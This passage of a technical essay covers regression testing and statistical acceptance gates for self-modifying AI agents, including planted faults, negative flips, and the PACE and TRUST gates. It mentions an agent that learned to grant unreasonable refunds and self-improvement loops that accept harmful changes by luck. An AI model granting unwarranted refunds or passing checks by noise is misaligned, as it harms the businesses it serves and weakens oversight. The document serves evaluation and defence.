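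| Planted fault | Task-success tests | Developer's quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool from an agent | 86% | 100% |
| Make a tool return errors or malformed data | 26% | 73% |
| Delete an agent's instructions | 32% | 38% |
| Permit a forbidden tool | 57% | 62% |

Because a changed order of steps counts as detection, a gate based only on pass rates would probably catch fewer faults. Tests of ordinary tasks are especially weak at detecting lost restrictions. In an airline system, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. If a fault removes that restriction, the agent can still answer every question correctly. Across 177 faults that let an agent make a forbidden call, the task-success tests caught the call in 50% of cases and the quick check in 56%. A third set of tests caught all of them, because it included requests that pushed each agent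 towards its forbidden tools. The 100% rate is partly due to how the faults were selected, since the researchers counted only those that this full set could expose.

An agent can also hide a fault by working around it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on testing customer-facing agents, reports that its tests caught an average of 28 out of 32 prompt faults but only 17 out of 29 tool faults. Sometimes the agent inferred the right value from the conversation and ignored the wrong one from the tool. Anthropic had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish working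 systems from broken ones.

The planted faults should be about as small as the losses the gate is meant to catch. Almost any test will reveal that a coding agent has lost its file editor, but that is little evidence that the metrics would detect a three-point decline. Developers also tend to plant faults they have already thought of. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way around this for ordinary software. A language model is given the existing tests and writes a fault intended to pass them. If the change passes, a larger set of tests checks whether it is a real fault. Developers could do the same with an agent's harness by asking a separate model for edits that would damage a listed ability without lowering any current metric.

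Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show that a wider set of tests can detect a regression that a narrower one misses. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The tests it chose had shown no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained that quality had fallen, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the models Claude Code uses, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to this prompt.

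The report doesn't give the number of tests in the wider set or how much their scores normally vary. With enough tests, at least one score will probably fall 3% by chance, although a drop on both models is less likely to be due to chance.

Testing a wider range of subjects wouldn't necessarily have caught another fault from the same period. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. The bug appeared only after a long pause, so any memory test without such a pause would have missed it. A list of the capabilities an agent must keep therefore needs to include the conditions in which it must keep them, such as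 long sessions, interrupted work and nearly full memory.

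## Building the regression suite

Once developers know what the agent must keep doing, they need tests for it. Anthropic's testing guide describes two kinds of test. *Capability tests* measure what an agent might learn to do, and they should start with a low pass rate so that they can show progress. *Regression tests* cover things the agent already does well and must not lose, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 90% on these suggests that something has broken. A *regression suite* is a set of regression tests that developers keep and run on every new version.

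Capability tests can become regression tests. Suppose an agent passes 15% of a set of refund tasks at first and 98% after several updates. The set can't measure much further improvement, but it would reveal a later update that made the agent worse at handling refunds, so the developers move it into the suite.

One successful run isn't enough reason to move a task into the regression suite. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three times in a row, and will then fail one run in four without having changed. Even very reliable tasks cause false alarms when there are many of them. An agent that passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time will pass all 50 in only 36% of runs.

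Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Good sources are the checks developers already do by hand, known bugs and user complaints. Two experts should agree on whether a result passes, and each task should have a reference solution that satisfies its graders. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, for example, asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location, so an agent could fail even if it wrote a correct script.

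The suite also needs cases in which the agent should decline to act. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds would have passed any test in which the customer deserved a refund.

### Comparing versions task by task

The pass rate of a regression suite is still a total, so developers also need to compare the two versions on each task. Here is an invented result for 100 tasks:

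| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 74 | 6 |
| Incumbent fails | 8 | 12 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 82%, but six tasks that used to pass now fail. Each of these is a *negative flip*. The *negative flip rate*, another name for the regression rate R in the single-score gate, is their share of all tasks:

NFR = (tasks the incumbent passes and the candidate fails) / N = 6 / 100 = 6%

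Some researchers divide by the number of tasks the old version passed, which gives 6 / 80 = 7.5%, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

These pass rates allow anywhere from 0 to 18 negative flips. If the two versions' failures were independent, the expected rate would be 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%. The observed 6% is 42% of that, so the two versions tend to fail on the same tasks.

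The term "negative flip", meaning a correct answer that becomes wrong after an update, comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of images, yet they differed on 10.4%, so replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2%. In another experiment, adding a training penalty for departing from the old network cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate stayed almost the same.

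In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They point out that users learn to work around a model's mistakes, so even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble.

Flips remain common in later models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares older and newer versions of several small open models. Average accuracy rose by at least four points in every update. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the newer models failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older versions had solved, a loss of at least 8% in every update. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the losses.

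A suite for a coding agent needs to include tasks that the old version solves confidently, even though retesting only the tasks on which it was unsure would save time. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but little better than chance on HumanEval.

Self-modifying agents show the same pattern. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents that had rewritten their harnesses, with eight attempts at every task. Each agent solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, and failed every attempt at some tasks that the original had solved at least once. One agent raised its average success rate on 97 banking tasks from 27.4% to 32.6%. It gained 13 tasks and lost 10, so the number it solved at least once rose from 53 to 56.

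Some of those ten losses may be noise. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. An unchanged agent tested twice this way would therefore appear to lose that task about one time in four.

Wang and colleagues also read a selection of runs to see what had changed. In four of the nine cases where an agent had become worse, it got a detail wrong, such as a date or a condition attached to a product. In three others, it stopped before finishing the job or failed to hand over the result. Both kinds of failure would be good targets for regression tests, because a program can usually check a date or the presence of a finished file.

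Negative flips, like the declines in EvoPathBench, mean little without a baseline from an unchanged agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rerunning the same harness changed the result on 6 to 8% of tasks, counting changes in both directions, while switching to a different harness changed 7 to 8%. Almost all of the difference between harnesses would have appeared without the switch, so it is weak evidence that each harness has its own strengths.

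Rerunning the incumbent also shows which tasks it passes every time, and losses on these are the most informative. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that finding regressions among these stable tasks requires comparing results task by task.

### Finding the cause of a loss in a robot agent

Grouping similar tasks can help developers find out why a new version has lost an ability. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes an agent that controls a robot arm and improves its library of movements after failures. The main benchmark has 40 simulated *cells*, each combining one task with one kind of change, such as new instructions or moved objects. The agent attempts each cell from 20 starting states.

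A proposed change must first pass a gate that runs the old and new versions from the same starting states. The new version must not have fewer total successes or more failures caused by the harness. It also must not have fewer successes in any cell that the underlying robot model can already handle without the harness.

One candidate passed this gate and then failed badly in the full evaluation. It took a movement designed for putting objects into a microwave and applied it to other appliances, including the flat top of a stove. These are the successes in the five cells that it damaged:

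| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plate on the stove | 20 | 0 |
| Turn on the stove and add the pan | 19 | 1 |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 17 | 0 |
| Put the moka pot on the stove | 17 | 0 |
| Turn on the stove and add the moka pot | 7 | 0 |

The agent's successes fell from 80 in 100 attempts to 1. It did as well as before on tasks that only involved turning the stove's knob or pushing something along its surface, which suggested that the problem was in placing objects on top. The arm was trying to insert them into a space 5 mm high. The developers removed the change, and all five cells recovered in the next evaluation.

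The total score would also have exposed a loss this large. Across the 39 cells for which both versions had results, successes fell from 540 to 466 out of 780. But the same round included a useful change, a new way to swing hinged doors, which raised one microwave task from no successes to five. If the developers had looked only at the total, they would have kept or discarded both changes together. Because they compared results cell by cell, they could keep the new door motion and remove the other change.

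Smaller losses in a cell are harder to interpret. A second candidate did better on the six cells it targeted and had no net effect on four cells chosen to detect regressions. In the full evaluation, however, successes in one group of ten tasks fell from 152 to 133 out of 200, with the largest fall in a single cell being from 20 to 14, and the developers kept the incumbent. When they later reran both versions on those tasks, each scored 153. Although a fall from 20 to 0 hardly needs a second test, a fall from 20 to 14 needs one before anyone calls it a regression.

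### Building tests from an agent's own history

An agent that writes its own skills has no ready-made benchmark for each one, but it has a record of using them. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian et al., 2026) uses that record to build a separate regression suite for every skill.

The system first stores up to 64 past runs in which the agent used the skill. It samples them at random from the skill's whole history, so early runs are as likely to be chosen as recent ones. Each record contains the task, every tool call, the final answer, the verdict on that answer and the version of the skill. The sample includes failed runs because they show what can go wrong.

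A language model then turns the records into eight tests. Each test has a reworded version of a past task as its input, and a condition that the agent's run has to meet. There are three kinds:

- An *outcome test* requires an answer equivalent to one already verified as correct.
- A *trace test* requires a particular step during the run, such as putting data into a standard format before calling a tool.
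- A *negative test* forbids a pattern seen in a failed run, such as giving an answer without evidence for it.

A program checks the condition where possible. If the check depends on meaning, a majority of five votes from language models decides the result. The test writer also labels each test as critical or a warning.

When the agent proposes an edit to a skill, the system runs the edited skill on all eight inputs. One of three things happens:

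- If every test passes, the system commits the edit, which becomes the new version.
- If critical failures make up more than half of the suite, the system rolls back to the old version at once.
- In all other cases, the agent learns which tests failed and how, and has up to three attempts to repair the edit. If any test still fails after that, the old version stays.

The severity labels therefore affect only whether the agent may attempt a repair. Even one failed warning-level check blocks the edit until the agent fixes the failure.

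Yi and colleagues illustrate the need for trace tests with a skill that searches for passages of text. The skill removes duplicates and then ranks the passages by how well their words match the question. An edit replaces this ranking method with a better one but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. If the test inputs contain no duplicates, the final answers stay the same and every outcome test passes. On other questions, copies of one passage would fill the top of the list. A trace test detects the mistake because it requires the agent to remove duplicates before ranking. The agent then restores the missing step and keeps the better ranking method.

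This example is hypothetical, but an experiment by Yi and colleagues with 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits supports the point. Using all three kinds of test instead of outcome tests alone reduced the share of harmful edits the system missed from 20% to 11%, and the share of harmless edits it blocked from 13% to 8%.

When outcome tests required an exact match with a stored answer, the system eventually rejected 33% of proposed edits instead of 14%, and the agent learned less. Many of the extra rejections were probably correct answers in a different form. Rewording the test inputs also helps, because it makes it harder for an edit to pass by suiting one phrasing. When the tests reused the original wording, the agent's loss on old tasks rose from 7.3 to 9.8 points.

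It also helps to have one model write the tests and a different one do the work. Yi and colleagues tried all 25 pairings of five models. For every agent, the worst test writer was the agent's own model, probably because the two had the same blind spots.

### What the tests achieved

Yi and colleagues combined their system with four existing methods for editing skills and tried each on three benchmarks. In each of the twelve combinations, they compared an agent with the tests to one without them, using the same stream of proposed edits. These are the ranges across the twelve:

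| Measure | Effect of the tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on old tasks | 8.3 to 11.4 points higher |
| Accuracy on new tasks | 0.8 to 1.5 points lower |
| Extra running time | 11.4% to 16.4% (14% in the main setting) |

The tests reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. In the main setting, the agent lost 18.7 points on old tasks without the tests and 7.3 points with them.

The system eventually rejected only about 12% of proposals, so it did not protect old abilities simply by blocking most changes. The chance to repair failing edits explains much of how the agent kept learning. A version that rejected every failing edit outright lost almost the same amount on old tasks, 7.6 points, but its accuracy on new tasks was 57.7%, compared with 60.9% when repairs were allowed.

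The tests have to stay fixed while the agent repairs an edit. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of handling them and counted how many of the accepted versions did worse on old tasks:

| Tests used during repair | Among versions accepted after a repair | Among all accepted versions |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests throughout | 9% | 6.0% |
| New tests from past runs at each attempt | 13% | 6.8% |
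| New tests written with the edit in view | 24% | 8.9% |

A test writer that can see the edit may treat the edit's new behaviour as correct and write tests that the edit passes. Drawing new tests from past runs avoids this problem, but it gives a failing edit another chance to get an easier set. This second chance has less effect across all accepted versions because about three quarters of proposals pass at the first attempt and need no repair.

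Keeping tests from one edit to the next mainly saves running time. When Yi and colleagues had the system write eight new tests from past runs for every edit, the agent lost 7.1 points on old tasks, about the same as with a stored suite, but the extra running time rose from 14.0% to 23.1%. When they limited the new tests to the same budget as the stored ones, the loss was 8.9 points.

The method worked less well on changes made by people. Yi and colleagues applied it to 204 past changes in a public collection of agent skills, 23 of which had later needed a fix for damaged behaviour. Of those 23, the system would have rejected 7, accepted 4 after a repair, and accepted the other 12, more than half, as they were. A rejection was still a useful warning, since 44% of rejected changes later needed a fix, compared with 7% of those accepted immediately.

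The tests also helped people review edits. In one experiment, 18 software-engineering students judged whether edits were harmful. They were right 55% of the time when they saw only the text of an edit and 85% of the time when they also saw the tests, and they took about a third less time with the tests.

### What a passing suite guarantees

Yi and colleagues give a limit on how much an edit can damage old abilities if it passes the suite. Take all the old tasks that depend on one skill, and score each from 0 (always fails) to 1 (always succeeds). Let C, the *coverage*, be the share of these tasks for which passing the suite guarantees that the score doesn't fall. The covered tasks then lose nothing, and each of the others can lose at most 1, so

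average loss ≤ C × 0 + (1 − C) × 1 = 1 − C

To estimate C, they sorted old tasks into groups by behaviour and counted a task as covered if at least one test came from its group. Depending on how they maintained the suite, coverage ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. The table compares the limit for a single edit with the agent's actual loss on old tasks after 1,000 rounds:

| Coverage | Largest loss the limit allows from one edit | Measured loss after 1,000 rounds |
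|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 29 points | 10.6 points |
| 0.81 | 19 points | 8.5 points |
| 0.86 | 14 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.89 | 11 points | 6.9 points |

The two columns measure different things, since the limit applies to the tasks of one skill and the measured loss to old tasks in general. The comparison still shows that the limit is loose, because it allows a single edit to cause a larger loss than the agent had over the whole run. At a coverage of 0.86, seven edits to the same skill could together remove 98 points, with each staying within the limit.

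The limit is loose because it assumes that the agent solved all the uncovered tasks before the edit and solves none of them afterwards. A more realistic calculation uses the agent's starting accuracy, about 66% in this experiment. If that figure also holds for the uncovered tasks, one edit can lower accuracy by at most 0.14 × 66, or about 9 points.

In another respect the limit is too optimistic, because tests can't fully guarantee the tasks they cover. After an accepted edit, 4.0% of the covered tasks did worse, compared with 18% of the uncovered ones. Since 86% of the tasks were covered, they still accounted for 58% of the total loss. If a covered task can lose its full score with probability e, the limit becomes

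average loss ≤ 1 − C + e × C

Yi and colleagues measured an error rate of 7% for tests judged by language models. With a coverage of 0.86, this error rate raises the limit from 14 to 20 points. The calculation also covers only one edited skill at a time, so it doesn't account for edits that pass separately but fail together.

The formula is therefore of little use as a safety guarantee, but developers can still learn from the measurements behind it. An uncovered task was about 4.5 times as likely to get worse as a covered one, so it is worth adding tests for untested behaviours. Because most of the loss was on covered tasks, making the existing tests more accurate could help at least as much.

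### How small a suite can be

The agent in the main experiment started with about 62 skills, so at eight tests per skill its suites held roughly 500 tests. Yi and colleagues also tried other sizes and, for each, added the agent's accuracy on old tasks to its accuracy on new ones. The sum was 116.0 with four tests per skill, 119.9 with eight and 119.8 with twelve, so going from eight to twelve brought no benefit on average.

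Some rarer failures don't show up in the average. One edit restricted a skill to a single customer's ID, and it passed because none of the eight test inputs involved another customer. With twelve tests, the system caught that edit, and the share of over-narrow edits it missed fell from 14% to 9%.

A simple calculation shows why. If a behaviour accounts for a share p of a skill's uses, and the system picks L test inputs at random, the probability that at least one of them involves that behaviour is

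1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

| Share of uses | 8 tests | 12 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 72% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 79% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 26% |

Random sampling works poorly for rare behaviours, so developers should write tests themselves for the important ones, such as refusing to delete a customer's account without permission.

For changes to a harness's code, developers can use *unit tests*, short programs that call one part of the code and check the result. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents TeSearch, a system that searches for small, effective suites. It repeatedly asks a language model to write suites of different sizes and keeps the best ones at each size. A suite's score is the share of the code's lines that its tests run multiplied by the share of planted faults they detect. The search begins to favour smaller suites only when this score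 is high.

Across 129 Python modules, suites averaged 29 to 39 tests, depending on the model that wrote them. With Claude Opus 4.8, the suites averaged 29 tests and a quality of 0.976 out of 1. When Cheng and colleagues removed the preference for small suites, the average grew to 85 tests, but quality fell slightly to 0.954. The extra tests mostly repeated checks already in the suite.

A suite can also be too small to be useful. Cheng and colleagues set the minimum at one test for each function that other code can call. With fewer tests, a single test has to check several functions, and its failure doesn't show which one broke.

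They then tried the suites on mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent. GPT-5.4 rewrote eight modules of the agent's harness in many ways, with goals such as making them faster or more robust. Two people checked the results, which left 217 rewrites that changed the module's behaviour and 253 that preserved it. The behaviour-changing rewrites imitated ways a sensible improvement could go wrong, such as storing a value the program should read again each time.

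| | The project's existing tests | TeSearch tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing rewrites rejected | 25.3% | 59.9% |
| Harmless rewrites rejected | 0% | 4.0% |
| Time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The existing tests mostly checked that each module did its main job. The new ones also checked details such as a default value or the type of error message, which other parts of the harness may rely on. The new tests were most useful for the code that interprets the model's output or prepares the text it reads. In the module that calls the language model, for example, the existing tests caught 1 of 38 behaviour changes and the new ones caught 16.

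Even the better suites missed about 40% of the behaviour changes. Their tests can also fail on deliberate improvements as well as harmful changes, so developers have to update a test when they intend to change the behaviour it checks. Unit tests don't run the language model, so they can't show whether a new prompt makes the agent worse, but they are fast enough to run on every code edit. Developers can then run the slower full tasks only for edits that pass and for changes to prompts and skills.

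## Deciding from noisy scores

An agent's score changes from run to run, so an acceptance gate can make two kinds of mistake. It can let through a candidate that has lost too much on a protected metric (a *false acceptance*), or keep the incumbent when the candidate should have replaced it (a *false rejection*).

A gate that compares raw scores will often accept worse candidates and reject equally good ones. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent at document search, and the two versions get different results on about 10 of the 100 test tasks. The measured difference will typically be off by about 3 points, so the candidate will score at least as high as the incumbent nearly a third of the time. An equally good candidate will score lower about 44% of the time. If the gate uses ten independent metrics like this and rejects any drop, it will reject a candidate that is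 equally good on all ten more than 99% of the time.

### What happens as metrics are added

Developers can limit false acceptances by requiring stronger evidence. In a test with a 5% error rate, a candidate with an unacceptable loss on a metric passes that metric's test at most 5% of the time. Ten such tests might seem to give a harmful candidate ten chances to slip through. But it has to pass all of them, including the test for the ability it has damaged. If that ability is document search, then

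P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the search test) ≤ 5%

This limit holds for any number of metrics, whether or not their errors are correlated. Statisticians call the method an *intersection-union test*, and drug regulators have long relied on it. For some disorders, including migraine, depression and Alzheimer's disease, regulators accept a treatment only if it has a significant effect on several measures. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* explains that each measure is tested separately at the 2.5% level. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* notes that these trials need no correction against false acceptance, but that their risk of rejecting an effective drug grows with the number of measures.

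The chance that a test passes a good candidate is its *power*. Two independent tests with 80% power both pass a good drug only 64% of the time. Ten independent tests with 90% power all pass a good candidate 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the tests tend to pass or fail together, which helps:

| Correlation between the errors of each pair | Chance that all ten tests pass |
|---|---|
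| 0 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 79% |
| 1 | 90% |

These figures assume normally distributed errors. The correlation here is between random errors in the scores, not the correlation between true effects that can hide a loss. Metrics computed from the same runs often have correlated errors, but developers rarely know the correlation in advance. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* recommends assuming a low value when planning a trial, because a higher correlation only increases the power.

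### Showing that a score has not fallen

A common shortcut is to reject a candidate only if its score has fallen significantly. With 100 tasks and 10% of results differing between versions, only a drop of about 5 points or more would be significant. A candidate that is truly 4 points worse would therefore pass about two times in three, and a test with fewer tasks would miss even larger drops.

A *non-inferiority test* instead requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. Both versions attempt the same n tasks. Let d be the candidate's pass rate minus the incumbent's, and let q be the share of tasks on which their results differ. If the versions are about equally good, the standard error of d (the typical size of its random error) is √(q/n). The candidate passes if

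d − 1.645 × √(q/n) > −ε

where ε is the margin. The number 1.645 gives a 5% error rate, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5% of the time.

To find the number of tasks, suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. In 80% of tests, d will be above −0.842 standard errors. For the candidate to pass in all those cases, the margin has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so

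n = q × 2.487² / ε²

With q = 10% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 0.10 × 6.18 / 0.0004, or about 1,550 tasks. For ten independent metrics to pass together 80% of the time, each needs a power of 0.8^(1/10) = 97.8%. That replaces 0.842 with 2.013 and raises the requirement to about 3,350 tasks per metric. Other margins give these approximate numbers:

| Margin | Tasks for one metric | Tasks for each of ten metrics |
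|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 | 13,400 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,350 |
| 5 points | 250 | 540 |
| 10 points | 60 | 130 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would be enough for a margin of about 3.5 points on a single metric.

Pairing the versions on the same tasks makes these numbers much lower, because neither version can happen to get an easier set. With a pass rate of 80%, each version would need about 4,950 tasks instead of 1,550 if the two attempted different tasks.

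The number of tasks needed also depends on q, the share of results that differ. The typical Darwin Gödel Machine edit described earlier switched 13 of 58 results, or 22%, which would raise the requirement at a 2-point margin to about 3,500 tasks. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small language models rewrote their own instructions, and the variance per task, which is close to q, ranged from 0.03 to 0.2. On a regression suite that the agent almost always passes, q might be only 2%, and about 310 tasks would be enough for the same margin.

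A non-inferiority test can reject a candidate whose true loss is within the margin. With 1,550 tasks and a 2-point margin, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes only about a third of the time. Developers who are willing to accept a 1-point loss need a wider margin or more tasks.

### Advice from online experiments

Technology companies have the same problem when they test a product change on many metrics at once. At Spotify, a change must significantly improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this rule needs two different corrections. If improving any one of S success metrics is enough, each metric adds a chance of a false positive, so each needs a false positive rate of 5%/S. The G guardrails can stay at 5%, but every test needs more power. For a good change to be approved 80% of the time,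 each test can wrongly fail it at most 20%/(G + 1) of the time. Without this correction, a harmless change would pass ten independent guardrail tests with 80% power each less than 11% of the time.

In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) warns against counting every metric in the first correction. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the right error rate for each success metric is 5%/2 = 2.5%. Dividing by all twelve metrics gives about 0.4%, which makes real improvements harder to detect without reducing the chance of wrongly passing a guardrail.

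Schultzberg also argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if a success metric has truly improved, because releasing the change is then correct. That doesn't hold for a gate meant to stop an agent from trading one capability for another, since a gain in coding doesn't make up for a loss in document search. The gate still guards against such a loss, because the search metric has its own test with a 5% error rate.

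A correction for multiple tests has to cover all the metrics when a fall on any one would trigger an alarm. With eight independent metrics tested at 5%, an unchanged agent would set off at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Developers who monitor a deployed agent and restore the old version after any significant fall therefore need a stricter threshold for each metric.

### Why a loop collects lucky changes

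The 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time, but a self-modifying agent may propose hundreds. If 100 of them are harmful, up to five will pass on average. A loop that keeps any candidate whose score rose will accept many more of the harmful ones.

An agent that chooses changes by noisy scores will also overestimate its gains. Suppose a candidate is truly 3 points worse than the incumbent and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The candidate will appear better 16% of the time. In those cases, noise raises the measured difference by an average of 4.6 points, so the agent records an average gain of 1.6 points when it has actually lost 3. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because choosing candidates by a noisy score also selects for favourable errors.

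Hu and Tang measured this effect in agents that wrote four new versions of their instructions in each round and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the task and model. When the agents reused the same 16 tasks for every decision, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on separate tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

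Requiring a minimum gain removes many changes that scored well only by luck. Hamm and Zhang started an agent from an already strong prompt, so that few real improvements remained. Without a minimum, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on a large separate test, and the true average fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. With a minimum gain of one standard error, the average never fell that far in any run, and the final improvement was about the same (3.4 points instead of 3.7). A minimum of two standard errors was too strict for these small gains and cut the improvement to 1.3 points.

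### PACE: betting on the candidate

A gate can also keep testing until the evidence is clear, which saves time on obvious cases. With an ordinary 5% test, though, checking after every task and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The gate in *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a betting game.

The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and PACE ignores those on which both pass or both fail. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its current wealth on the candidate at each remaining task. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate passes and by 0.5 if only the incumbent passes. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

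If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, which keeps the error rate at or below 5% however often PACE checks. A clearly better candidate can pass after eight wins in a row, while one that loses four times needs fifteen wins.

Shawn tested PACE on agents built on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 tasks to decide on changes and another 120 to check those decisions. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. A simple rule that kept any higher-scoring prompt accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the 120 checking tasks. PACE accepted only the useful change and needed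 about 18% fewer test attempts. With the larger of the two models in this experiment, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and by 54 points with the simple rule, whose results varied widely between runs.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below where it started. PACE made fewer than one change per run on average, and accuracy stayed about the same.

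Much of this benefit comes from testing at all. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. Hu and Tang found less harm from the simple rule than Shawn did. They saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but not in their larger, preregistered study. In that study they also tried two stricter rules, neither of them PACE, and these didn't beat the simple rule over whole runs.

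PACE can also miss small improvements, however many tasks it uses. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. It is truly better, but with bets of half the wealth, the average change in the logarithm of wealth is

0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = −0.034

so wealth tends to shrink. The candidate has to win more than 63% of these tasks for wealth to tend to grow. If the versions differ on 10% of tasks, that means a true gain of at least 2.6 points. Betting a fifth of the wealth would let PACE detect the 60% candidate eventually, at the cost of slower decisions on obvious ones.

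### TRUST: an error budget for the whole run

PACE controls the error rate for each candidate, so mistakes can still accumulate over a long run. *SGM (2025)* instead describes a statistical version of the Gödel machine that limits the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run. It divides a fixed error budget among all its decisions, which leaves very little for each.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) introduce TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful. An update counts as harmful if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen margin. They set this margin at 10 points and the permitted share at 30%.

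Before testing each candidate, TRUST sets how strong the evidence has to be. In a run of 30 rounds, splitting the budget of 0.30 equally gives each round 0.30 / 30 = 0.01. TRUST multiplies this share by one more than the number of updates accepted so far to get the round's error rate. The error rate for the first candidate is therefore 1%, so its evidence has to reach 1 / 0.01 = 100. After four acceptances, the error rate is 5%, and evidence of 20 is enough.

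The rule can loosen as TRUST accepts more updates because each further mistake makes up a smaller share of them. If TRUST has already accepted four updates, a harmful fifth update will be at most one fifth of all those accepted by the end. If the chance of accepting it is 5%, it adds at most 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 to the expected share of harmful updates. Adding these contributions over all 30 rounds gives at most 0.30. TRUST also uses a language model to judge each candidate before the test and gives promising ones more of the budget, so a poor judgement can waste budget but can't push the expected share above the limit.

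TRUST accumulates evidence by betting, as PACE does, but it bets that the candidate has not lost 10 points or more. A task on which both versions do equally well supports that bet, so TRUST can accept an update that brings no improvement. When TRUST reuses a validation task, it makes the bet slightly less favourable, because the agent may have adapted to that task.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks, covering questions about several documents, reading with arithmetic, and programming. They used two models, 200 validation tasks and 300 test tasks, and ran each combination five times for 30 rounds. These are the averages over the six combinations:

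| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates with no gain | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM (less strict version) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST cut the share of accepted updates that brought no gain from 45.59% to 2.78%, and all the remaining errors came from two of its 30 runs. PACE made fewer errors, but TRUST ended with a higher score than PACE in all six combinations. TRUST's 1.2-point lead over the simple rule could be chance, and the simple rule finished ahead in two combinations. The clearer advantage of TRUST over the simple rule is that the agent rarely got worse along the way. SGM avoided mistakes mainly by accepting almost no updates, and a stricter version accepted none.

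The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It would allow 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. It also holds only if the correction for reused tasks is large enough, which developers can't check directly. When Gao and colleagues removed the correction in one combination, the share of accepted updates with no gain rose from 10% to 23%.

PACE and TRUST were tested on a single overall score, so neither experiment shows that the method stops an agent from trading one ability for another. Developers could run a TRUST-style test on each protected metric and accept a change only if it passes all of them. By the intersection-union argument, they would need no further correction for the number of metrics, but they would reject good changes more often.

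### When the evaluator is too generous

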